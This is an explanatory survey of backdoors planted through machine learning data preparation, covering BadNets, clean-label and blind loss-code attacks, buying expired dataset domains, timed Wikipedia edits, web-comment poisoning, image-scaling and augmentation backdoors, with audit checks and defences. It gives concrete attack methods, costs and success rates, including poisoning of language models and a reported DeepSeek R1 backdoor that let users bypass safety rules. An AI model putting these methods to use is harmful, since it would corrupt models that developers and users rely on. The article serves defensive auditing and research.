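# Backdoors planted in machine learning data preparation: stealth, computational cost and defence

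## What a data-pipeline backdoor is, and what "hidden" and "cost" mean

A backdoor in a machine learning model is behaviour that the model learns in training and that appears only when an input meets a condition the attacker chose. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. The pattern, phrase or property that activates the backdoor is called its trigger. An attacker plants a data-pipeline backdoor through the examples that developers collect for training or through the code that prepares those examples. Some attackers instead edit a model after it has been trained.

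Attackers can tamper with training data because developers who need a great deal of it seldom make it all themselves. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts ordinary computer security, which works by keeping strangers out, with dataset building, which takes text and pictures from anonymous, unverified web sources. An outsider can leave a corrupted file on a website for a crawler to collect, or send it directly to a service that gathers user submissions. Data poisoning, the adding or altering of training examples, is the most common way to insert a backdoor in the attack literature, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US research programme on the problem.

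### From a photograph or a review to a training batch

Data preparation is everything done to data before the model trains on it: collecting, cleaning, labelling, resizing, augmenting, condensing (reducing a large set to a small one) and ordering. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) includes two tasks that illustrate this.

One task is to count the faces in a photograph. The raw data is a collection of photos in which people have tagged the individuals. The preparation code crops each photo to a square that includes every tagged face, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, counts the tags, and labels the photo 1, 2, 3, 4, or "5 or more". Of the 22,424 training photos, 14,081 show a single person, so the code picks photos with more people more often than their share of the data. It then passes photos to the model in batches of 64. Many pipelines also use augmentation,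 which randomly crops or flips each photo so that the model receives a slightly different version every time.

The other task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The collector takes a review from the IMDb website along with its label. The code uses up to 128 words of each review, splits them into tokens (the word fragments that a language model handles), and groups the reviews into batches of 32.

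The training program runs the model on each prepared batch, measures how far the outputs are from the labels (the loss), and adjusts the model's weights to reduce that error. Training fits the model to whatever numbers and labels preparation produced, and nobody looks at the original photograph again, so a label falsified at an earlier step counts as much as a correct one.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration in *BadNets*. They stamped a small patch, the trigger, on copies of some training images, changed the copies' labels to the answer they wanted from the model, and trained on the mixture. If a stamped picture of a stop sign is labelled "speed limit", only the trigger connects the picture to the label, as Goldblum and colleagues put it. A patch is easy to learn, so the model comes to rely on it.

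Their toy example used handwritten digits. The trigger was a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. In one version, they trained the network to read every marked digit as the next digit up. It did so on more than 99% of marked images, while its error rate on unmarked images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an honestly trained network.

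A well-known example is a traffic-sign network with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

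A customer who receives such a network would normally test it on a validation set, which is labelled images held back from training, and accept it if the accuracy is high enough. Those images are all clean, so nothing triggers the backdoor and the network passes. But the average accuracy hides a drop on clean speed-limit signs, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square as the trigger and to 76.3% with a sticker of a bomb. A tester who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, but would have found it hard to tell an attack from an ordinary bad training run on that evidence alone.

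The networks of 2017 are history, but the method is not. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, still treat poisoning of the dataset as the canonical way in, and describe a long line of less conspicuous triggers: faint blended patterns, natural-looking reflections, slight warps of the whole image. What these have in common is a trigger rule, a function that takes an input and returns 1 if it counts as a trigger and 0 if it does not. (Some papers call this function the verifier.)

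The rule need not involve tampering with the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a review classifier to call any review positive if it mentioned the director Ed Wood. It did so 98% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 91%. Anyone who writes the name sets off the backdoor without knowing it. This example doesn't fully fit the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) treats backdoor attacks as requiring control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. That is right when the trigger is a patch, but when it is a name that turns up in reviews anyway, the attacker needs to control only the training.

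### The basic measures

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is that number divided by the size of the training set. A hundred poisoned images among 50,000 make a rate of 0.2%. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* cites successful attacks at a rate of 1% in recommender systems built on language models, and at rates as low as 0.005% in other settings. The rate alone is a poor measure of the attacker's work, since 0.005% is 50 examples in a million but 50,000 in a billion. The count can be more informative, as in the finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough for language models of quite different sizes.

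Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Papers calculate this rate differently, which can mislead readers. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) leaves out test images that already belong to the attacker's target class, while the formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues counts every test image. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor, which ignores the trigger. The survey's formula gives an attack success rate of 10%, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class, while Turner and colleagues' formula gives zero. This difference hardly matters when an attack succeeds 99% of the time, but it matters a lot when someone reports that a defence has cut success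 to 12%.

The poisoned examples in *BadNets* are dirty-label, meaning that the label doesn't match the picture. Anyone who looks at a poisoned example can see the mistake, so Turner and colleagues tested how hard these examples are to find. They poisoned 100 images out of 50,000, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted. The 300 worst-fitting images included about 20 poisoned ones, whereas a random selection of 300 would have included fewer than one on average. The ranking missed most of the poisoned images, but finding 20 that are stamped and mislabelled is enough to tell an inspector that something is wrong.

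A clean-label attack uses only poisoned examples whose labels look right to a person. When Turner and colleagues simply stamped the trigger patch on correctly labelled images, only one class got above 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning, because learning the patch does little to help a model that can already recognise the bird. They then altered the pictures slightly before adding the patch, which made the bird harder for a model to recognise but not for a person, and the model relied on the patch instead. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes clean-label attacks as needing a higher poisoning rate and reaching a lower success rate than attacks that can change labels.

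### Three attackers

What an attacker can do depends on their access. Many attackers can only contribute data. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025), which concerns models that classify and write program code, describes such an attacker. They publish repositories, propose changes to popular projects, post snippets on developer forums, and inflate the star counts that make a repository look worth collecting. They have no access to the victim's private data, machines or model, and they depend on enough of the planted data surviving collection and cleaning.

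A company that takes all its own training pictures with secure cameras shuts out malicious data contributors, but it is still vulnerable to an attacker who can alter its preparation code. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists source code control as a separate capability and includes third-party libraries, which are often open source. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrate a similar attack on the code that computes the loss, one step after preparation. The tampered code creates examples containing the trigger in memory during training, so the stored dataset stays clean. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data or the resulting model. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photos, the attack made a model label 99% of images with a small pixel pattern as "hen".

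Other attackers control training itself or the weights it produces. The attacker in *BadNets* is one of these, even though the method is data poisoning. *BadNets* assumes that a customer outsources training to a dishonest trainer, who can also change the learning settings. In some of the digit experiments, training would not converge without such changes. Goldblum and colleagues recount that separate work by Chen and colleagues, also in 2017, showed that the method succeeds without access to training and with far fewer poisoned examples. An attacker with access to the weights can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data.

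*Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions), distinguishes between attackers at different points in the pipeline. One sells the developer poisoned records of agents at work. Another publishes a pretrained model containing a backdoor that may survive the developer's own fine-tuning on clean data. A third has no access to the records and instead poisons the environment in which the developer collects them. All of them want to plant the same backdoor, but a defence against one may not stop the others. For instance, checking the records does not help if the base model already contains the backdoor.

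### Hidden from whom

An attack may be hidden from one observer but obvious to another. Three kinds of observer might catch it. A data inspector examines the data by eye or with statistics, a code reviewer reads code changes and measures the code's running time and memory use, and a model tester tests the finished model. The table shows how visible three of the attacks above are to each observer, assuming that the model tester checks only accuracy on clean inputs.

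| Attack | Inspecting the data | Watching code and resource use | Testing clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with a changed label | Exposed: labels are wrong | Hidden if it arrives as data | Hidden: 89.3% against 90.0% |
| Patch with a label that looks right | Partly hidden: only the pictures look altered | Hidden if it arrives as data | Hidden: normal without the trigger |
| Tampered loss code | Hidden: stored data are clean | Exposed: altered lines, extra time and memory | Hidden: 65.3% with or without the backdoor |

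Every one of these attacks is "stealthy" by the right-hand column, which is why the word is worth so little without an observer attached.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that running time and memory use vary a great deal with hardware and batch size, so the extra use leaves an attack "exposed" only to someone who knows what a clean run should take on the same set-up. In 2020 many popular frameworks had no such baseline. Anyone could read the altered lines of code, but the tests that came with three widely used code repositories checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

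A tester can also examine a model's internal activity as well as measure its accuracy. In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. However, they knew the trigger and could compare signs with and without it, which a defender usually cannot do. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) cites recent evidence that poisoning can leave separable signatures in a model's internal features. It also notes that earlier attacks support their claims of stealth with ad hoc metrics or results against particular defences, which is a much weaker standard than being undetectable by any feasible test.

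### What the attacker spends

"Cost" is similarly ambiguous. One cost is the poisoned examples, since the attacker has to make them and get them past the collector, and each is one more thing for an inspector to find. Vassilev and colleagues note that filtering the training data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it, so adding more poisoned examples may make the attack more likely to succeed but easier to detect.

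Offline cost is the computation that attackers run on their own machines before the victim's pipeline runs. Pasting a patch onto an image takes almost none. Altering bird images as Turner and colleagues did takes more, because the attacker needs either an image generator or a surrogate model that stands in for the victim's, and then a separate optimisation for each image. MetaPoison, a 2020 poisoning attack for making a model misclassify one chosen image without a trigger, takes much more. It simulates the victim's training with an ensemble of models and, as Goldblum and colleagues report, needs numerous GPUs to run efficiently.

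Runtime overhead is the extra time and memory that tampered code uses while the victim's pipeline runs. The victim supplies these resources, and the attacker risks somebody noticing the extra use. In the attack on the loss code, each tampered batch needs one extra forward pass through the model and two extra backward passes, the computationally heavy step that determines how to change the weights. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the overhead considerably by tampering with only some of the batches.

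An attacker can often reduce one of these by increasing another. Clean labels make the data look better but require more poisoned examples and more offline computation. Tampered code needs no poisoned examples in storage, but it adds runtime overhead and some lines in a repository that a reviewer might read. The original patch needed hardly any computation but many poisoned examples. Gu and colleagues remarked that their digit attack worked with backdoored images at "only 10%" of the training set. A dishonest trainer can add that many at will, but it would be very hard for someone who has to slip examples into a web crawl.

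## Tracing who can change the stored data, and for how long

An auditor can begin by listing everyone who could change the data before the freeze, which is when the developer holds a private copy and stops fetching new material. The auditor then records, for each person, the period in which a change they made would have ended up in that copy.

Many people can be in a position to change a public dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that a developer who downloads one trusts its maintainer, the people who moderate its content, whoever wrote the download tool, and every website that hosts a piece of it. For LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, those websites span 5.6 million domains. The researchers found two ways for an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge to gain the ability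 to change such data.

### Buying a listed address

To avoid storage costs and legal trouble over privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many picture datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each. Every developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later, and gets whatever those addresses return that day. Carlini and colleagues call the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

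The simplest way to change the content is to buy the domain. Owners often let domains expire, and anyone can then register them and decide what every address on them returns. The buyer can't change the captions, which are in the published list, but can use them to choose domains. For example, an attacker who wants a model to label a particular photo "apple" would look for expired domains whose captions mention apples and serve that photo from all of them. The researchers simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M with ten target labels, replacing 1,000 pictures for each, and it worked for 60% of the targets. These attacks had no trigger, so they show that poisoned data can reach a model this way, but a backdoor would have to be tested separately.

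The researchers counted a domain as expired only if lookups from two data centres failed in both May and August 2022, and as buyable only if a registrar was also offering it for sale. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied, which is about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M. In their table, the share that $1,000 would buy ranges from at least 0.01% for two collections published in 2023 to at least 0.61% for FaceScrub, a 2014 set of celebrity faces. Their running text gives the range as 0.02% to 0.79%. Older lists are generally easier to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but new lists are also vulnerable. On the day COYO-700M came out, $1,000 would have bought 0.1% of it, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some of the early domains had already expired.

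An attacker who takes over a domain can change the pictures it serves for as long as they keep paying the fee. This affects only developers who download the dataset after the takeover, so the researchers measured how many still do. They bought six expired domains per dataset, answered every picture request with an error, and logged who sent it. They counted a dataset download only if a visitor requested at least 90% of the listed files on those domains. They recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. People seldom downloaded the largest lists in full, but smaller datasets such as LAION-Aesthetics draw their pictures from them, so an auditor has to trace a small dataset back to the list it came from.

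Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets in their original study. Six datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each picture, a fingerprint that changes with any change to the file, and the most popular download tool has an option to check it. The maintainers of LAION-400M made the hashes optional, because a strict check also discards pictures that a website has only resized. Three more datasets came out after the first version of the paper, all without hashes. The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers agreed, but replied that this protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade.

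In 2025, someone who took over a listed domain could still change what a dataset's users downloaded. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that LAION-5B, a list of five billion pictures, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child abuse material in it, and returned in August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B. The clean-up removed 2,236 links and left about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). It matched links and hashes against records of known illegal content, so it would not detect a domain that had changed hands. CommonPool, a dataset from the same web source, is also a list of addresses, and *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that its users scrape the listed websites themselves when they download it.

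Links also keep breaking. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) drew 10,000 pairs from a Re-LAION release and reports that a large portion of the original addresses were no longer available. Its researchers kept only addresses that responded to a request, which is a reasonable way to get working images, but a domain that an attacker controls would respond too. A broken link doesn't mean that the domain is for sale, so these findings can't be used to update the 2023 prices.

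### Editing a page just before a snapshot

With the other route, an attacker needs to control a page only briefly. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead publishes snapshots, complete copies of the encyclopedia, which developers use for training. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever a page contained when the copying program reached it. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for an edit timed to exploit this.

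When researchers studied the copying programs in 2022, they could predict when each article would be copied. The programs went through the English articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, taking nearly a day. If they reached an article three hours into one run, they would reach it about three hours into the next, and Wikimedia, which runs the site, publishes when each run starts. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time, which was itself uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average. Editors took more than an hour to make about 32% of reversions.

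A malicious edit fails if it is made after the program has copied the page, or so early that an editor removes it first. The researchers estimated each article's chance of avoiding both, and found that the best timing gave an average of 6.5% across all articles. This is the share of edits that would survive if someone edited every article once, though the researchers describe it as being able to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. In Davies and Gal's *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned samples were enough for a backdoor. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would need to make about 3,850 edits in roughly a day to get that many poisoned articles into one snapshot.

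That many edits would probably run into Wikipedia's rate limits and bans, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. But their estimate allows only one attempt per article, and a real attacker could try again or pick pages that few people watch. Nobody has tested the figure directly, because the researchers made no edits for ethical reasons. Of 35 non-English Wikipedias, 22 looked easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the schedule easier to predict.

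This attack costs almost no money, but the attacker needs good timing and accounts that moderators haven't blocked. An old account with a history of ordinary edits would presumably last longer than a new one. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of reversions caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the process. Because Wikipedia logs the exact time of every edit, a developer can get much of the same protection alone by comparing the snapshot with the log and removing whatever editors deleted over the next few days.

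Governments have since taken up both warnings. The US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). CADE's summary of that guidance, *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, lists expired domains and timed edits among the risks.

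### Commenters, uploaders, labellers and staff

An attacker can add text to a web page through an open comment form, without buying the site or getting past a moderator. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a 0.13% chance per page that text posted this way reaches a finished training corpus. The text must get through every stage in between, including capture by Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most of the text in several open corpora. At 0.13% per page, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to post on about 190,000 pages. The paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages to allow for error, and describes posting on that scale as feasible with automated commenting.

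Only 7.2% of natural comments survive text extraction and quality filtering after the archive captures the page. Replacing them with adversarial text did not significantly change that rate, so the filters reduce the amount of poison without detecting it. The attacker's best protection is that nobody reads the corpus, but a search for near-identical passages could expose a comment pasted on 190,000 pages unless the attacker rewords it each time.

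Shared repositories increase the number of people who can change the data. *DIPBox* (2026) examined datasets of brain tumour images on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, and found exact duplicates across different uploads. One dataset might consist of pictures from an earlier upload, despite having a more restrictive licence. The paper is about licence violations, but anyone who re-uploads a dataset could also have altered a picture or a label. Duplicates can help an auditor detect this, because if the same scan has a tumour in one copy but not in another, somebody made a mistake or a deliberate change.

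*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) names crowdsourced labelling and insiders as points of attack. Crowdsourcing lets outsiders change a picture's label but not the picture itself. Someone who buys a domain has the opposite access, to the picture but not its caption. The usual check on labellers is to give the same item to several people and look for workers who keep disagreeing with the rest. This fails if one person controls most of the accounts used to label an item.

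Insiders are the hardest to place on the list because they may be able to alter anything on it, including the records an auditor would use. They can make changes until the last training batch. An outsider with a stolen staff password has the same access. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) open with such a case, in which intelligence operatives steal engineers' credentials to learn how a company filters its data. Their recommendations include access controls and tamper-proof logs, so that a person who changes the data can't also erase the evidence.

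Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) goes further and proposes a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into a model. In this self-described rough research note, the author suspects that the leading AI companies don't yet keep one. If they don't, even an honest company might be unable to tell an auditor what data its model was trained on, let alone who handled it.

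The table below covers the main routes. A buyer of vendor data is also exposed to everyone who could change the data while the vendor held it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reports that, under the government guidance, buyers should check where third-party data came from, require digital signatures, and make vendors verify the data's integrity.

| Route | What the attacker pays | When a change gets in | Record that remains | Check that could reveal it |
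|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domain | Under $60 a year for 0.01% of a dataset | Any download after the purchase | Domain registration date; the downloaded file | Compare with the original picture; look for a new owner |
| Timed Wikipedia edit | Precise timing; unblocked accounts | Minutes to hours before the page is copied | Full edit log with times and accounts | Remove text that editors soon reverted |
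| Web comments | Automated posting on 100,000 to 1 million pages | From posting until the crawl | The archived page; perhaps the site's own logs | Search for repeated passages |
| Shared code or dataset | Time to build a trusted account | From upload or accepted change until download | Version history, if the host keeps it | Compare versions and duplicate copies |
| Crowdsourced labels | Labelling time; one or more accepted accounts | While the labelling job runs | Worker account for each label, if kept | Compare several workers' answers |
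| Insider | Risk of dismissal or prosecution | Until training ends | Access logs, if the insider can't edit them | Compare with an independent copy |

A changed file is weak evidence of an attack by itself. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M with a download made about nine months after its release and found 183 million altered pictures. In the few thousand domains they sampled, the changes had ordinary explanations, such as domains being up for sale. The check in the first row therefore looks for a change of domain owner as well as a changed picture.

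### Real incidents

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a deployed model by poisoning its training data. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had been bought and were serving altered pictures. In Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million pictures whose originals they had kept, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who returned an advertisement for every picture. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, but they could check only a sample of its domains with altered pictures.

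The nearest thing to a confirmed case involves DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" backdoored it by placing text in public code repositories, and that the backdoor let users bypass its safety rules, but their source is a post that Pliny co-wrote. Confirming this would require DeepSeek's training records, or at least a test showing that the model responds to the trigger with web search switched off, since a model that can search might find the text online.

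Other lists of incidents mix attacks with experiments. Two of the four cases that Hershkovitz presents as real-world poisoning are research. One is a 2018 study of models for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, and the other is the 2023 work on Wikipedia and LAION, in which the researchers poisoned no public data. The remaining two are real events, but neither is a backdoor. In 2016 users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay changed its behaviour by talking to it after release, so no stored dataset was involved. The Russian-linked Pravda network has placed propaganda in sources including Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it.

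OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert industry that puts false data and backdoors into large models. This report is harder to assess because it is an AI-generated summary in an incident database, and the OECD warns that the summary does not represent its official views. Treating it as a documented case would require a named model and some technical evidence.

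How quickly a chatbot repeats planted text can help to rule out training as the cause. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Developers don't collect data, train a model and release it in a day, so the chatbots had almost certainly found the page through live search.

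Some people are now openly trying to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, a service that website owners can connect to their sites to send selected visitors, such as AI crawlers, text that resembles technical documentation and program code but contains semantic errors. The text appears to be meant to damage models generally, without a trigger. It poisons training data only if a crawler stores the pages and a developer trains on them. The service generates new text for every request, so an auditor has no original to compare with, but fetching the same address twice will return two different documents.

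## Checking the preprocessing steps: resizing, augmentation, condensation and ordering

A model can be backdoored even if every file in the developer's private copy of the training dataset matches its published hash. An attacker who knows how the preparation code works, or who can alter it, can turn clean-looking files into poisoned batches. An auditor therefore has to check the output of each preparation step as well as its input.

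### Resizing

Most image models accept pictures of only one size. The image classifier VGG19 takes 224 by 224 pixels, and InceptionV3 takes 299 by 299. Photographs are usually larger, so the preparation code shrinks them, and many scaling methods use only some of the original pixels. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the crudest method, keeps one source pixel for each pixel of the small picture and discards the rest, as *Adversarial RAW* (2022) illustrates. If a square photo is shrunk this way from 1,024 pixels a side to 224, only about one pixel in 21 affects the result.

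The grid below is a 6 by 6 pixel greyscale picture, where 0 is black and 255 is white. Every pixel is light grey except one.

```
200 200 200   200 200 200
200 200 200   200 200 200
200 200 200   200 200 200

200 200 200   200 200 200
200 200 200   200  20 200
200 200 200   200 200 200
```

Suppose a scaler shrinks this to 2 by 2 pixels by keeping the centre pixel of each 3-by-3 block. The result is:

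```
200 200
200  20
```

After resizing, one dark pixel out of 36 fills a quarter of the picture. A person looking at the large version might mistake the dot for dust, but the model receives a picture with a dark bottom right corner, which could serve as a trigger.

With a real photo, the attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the shrunken version match the picture they want. They don't need to know the model, but they do need to know the final size and the scaling method, because a scaler that kept the top left pixel of each block would have returned four 200s. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) reports that the attack also worked on image services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu and others, which keep their scaling details secret. Those attacks made trained models give wrong answers but did not plant backdoors.

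Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the method to hide a *BadNets* trigger in training data. They used CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and enlarged the pictures from 32 to 256 pixels a side so that the pipeline would shrink them. The trigger was a black square in the lower left corner. With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded almost every time, and accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. The success rate was the same whether the square was hidden or visible in the stored files.

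Someone glancing through those files would probably miss the square. A closer look shows odd noise where the square will appear, because black contrasts strongly with the surrounding pixels. The labels are also false, as in the original *BadNets*, so an inspector who compared pictures with labels could catch the attack without noticing the square.

Quiring and Rieck also used image scaling to hide an attack that leaves the labels correct. They blended a faint copy of one dog photo into photos of cats, and made the dog appear only after the images are shrunk. The stored files show ordinary cats labelled "cat", so someone inspecting them would find very little wrong. This attack isn't a backdoor, because it has no trigger and only makes the model misclassify that one dog photo.

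The easiest check is to look at the images at the exact size the model receives, after the pipeline's own code has shrunk them. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) includes an image of a sloth that turns into a shark when shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels with the default settings of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. The paper warns that reviewers can see a harmless image at both full size and intermediate sizes.

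Nobody can look at millions of pictures, so researchers have also tried automatic tests. Two early ones shrink a picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original. One compares the number of pixels at each brightness, and the other compares how far those pixels lie from the centre. Quiring and Rieck found that both missed the hidden square, which is too small to change the totals much. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, got better results with newer tests, which they tried on all the major learning platforms. These tests reliably caught attacks that change the whole shrunken picture, even when the attacker had adapted to them. They also performed strongly when the attack changed only a small part of it, as a patch does.

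A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a scaler that averages over all the pixels. In the grid above, the block with the dark dot has an average of (8 × 200 + 20) / 9 = 180, so the shrunken picture is light grey with one very slightly darker corner. To bring that average down to 20, the attacker would have to darken the whole block, which would leave a visibly dark corner in the large picture too. Several image libraries already include this method, called area scaling, according to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) report a defence that prevents every variant of the attack, which they tested against attackers who knew about it. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, adds in *Preventing Image Scaling Attacks on Machine Learning* that only a few existing scaling algorithms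 withstand the attack, and that the researchers can also reconstruct attacked pictures.

An auditor can test whether a pipeline's scaler averages all the pixels or skips some by feeding it a grid like the one above and moving the dark dot through all nine positions in the block. A scaler that averages will return 180 every time, while one that skips pixels will return 200 whenever the dot is on a skipped pixel.

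Quiring and Rieck point out that prevention blocks the attack without revealing that anyone tampered with the data. To check for tampering, a developer can shrink each picture twice, once with the old scaler and once by averaging, and look at the pictures where the two results differ most. Untampered photos of foliage or woven cloth will differ too, so a large difference is only a reason to look more closely. Rieck said in a press release from the researchers' university, TU Braunschweig (2020), that no real attacks had been reported by that August.

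### Augmentation

Augmentation code might flip, tilt or blur a photo of a cat, but it keeps the label "cat", so the model learns that a tilted cat is still a cat. Developers often take this code from outside libraries without reading it. *Augmentation Backdoors* (Rance, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents three tampered versions that leave the stored dataset clean and don't require access to the model during training.

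The simplest version uses the transformation itself as the trigger. The code rotates a random share of the pictures by 45 degrees, as code without a backdoor might, but it also relabels them as a single class chosen by the attacker. On CIFAR-10, the trained model put every rotated test picture in that class. Its accuracy on clean pictures was 94.66%, compared with 94.43% for a model trained without the backdoor. Blurring worked equally well. Upside-down pictures were slightly harder for the model to learn. The attack succeeded on 98.73% of them, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

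Anyone who prints a few hundred augmented pictures with their labels will see rotated cats labelled as something else, and a code reviewer can find the line that changes the label. Both checks are less useful for CutMix, which augments data by pasting part of one picture into another, because CutMix normally changes labels too. Rance and colleagues also used CutMix as a trigger, with a success rate above 99% on CIFAR-10.

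Rotation and blur triggers are easier to discover than a secret patch, because both effects are common in photographs and developers often test models on rotated or blurred pictures to check robustness. A model that assigns all of these pictures to one class would fail such a test badly. Rance and colleagues did not try this, but it follows from their success rates.

Another of their attacks evades code review. Some developers augment data with a generator, a neural network that produces new variations on real training pictures. The researchers trained a generator on handwritten digits so that, when given a picture of a one, it sometimes returned a zero with a trigger patch. These pictures kept the label "one", so a model trained on them learned to classify zeros with the patch as ones. A reviewer would see only normal code, because the malicious behaviour is stored in the generator's weights.

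Rance and colleagues call this attack clean-label because the code never touches the labels, but the generator's output includes zeros labelled "one", so an inspector who looked at it would disagree. The attack also greatly reduces accuracy on clean data. In the best run on digits, 99.65% of triggered pictures produced the wrong answer, but clean accuracy fell from 99.25% to 83.30%. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets, clean accuracy fell from 84.14% to 26.21% in the only run with 100% success. A developer would notice that drop immediately, but might well blame a poor generator rather than suspect an attack.

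The least noticeable of the attacks, which produces no wrong labels or strange pictures, tampers with AugMix. This augmentation method applies random chains of simple transformations to a picture and blends the results with the original. AugMix normally draws the proportions of the blend at random, but in the tampered version the attacker controls how they are chosen.

This can plant a backdoor because a batch affects the model only through its gradient. Training computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the loss on that batch, and uses it to update the weights. Two batches of completely different pictures therefore have the same effect on the model if they have the same gradient.

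The tampered code trains a surrogate model alongside the victim's. For each batch it attacks, it makes a poisoned copy in memory, with trigger patches and false labels, and computes that copy's gradient on the surrogate. It then adjusts the blend proportions of the clean pictures to bring their gradient as close as possible to the poisoned copy's. Only the clean pictures, with their true labels, go to the victim's model.

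Rance and colleagues first trained a CIFAR-10 model normally for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and then gave it ten of these batches. With batches of 128 pictures, the model gave the attacker's answer for 95.77% of triggered pictures. Clean accuracy was 79.10%, down from 83.83% without the attack. The surrogate had the same design as the victim's model, but someone who publishes a general-purpose library could not count on such a match.

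Inspecting the augmented images won't reveal the attack, because unmodified AugMix could have produced every one of them. Reviewing the code is much more likely to reveal it, since there is no good reason for an augmentation routine to contain a second model and an optimisation loop. The loop's search also takes a noticeable amount of time. A developer can also make the routine draw its random numbers from a generator whose seed, or starting value, they have recorded. The blend proportions should then match those from an independent run with the same seed.

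### Condensation

Condensation, or dataset distillation, replaces a large dataset with a small synthetic one. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the original method, which reduced the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to 100, ten for each class. A model trained on those 100 images was 64.6% accurate, compared with 84.8% for one trained on the full set.

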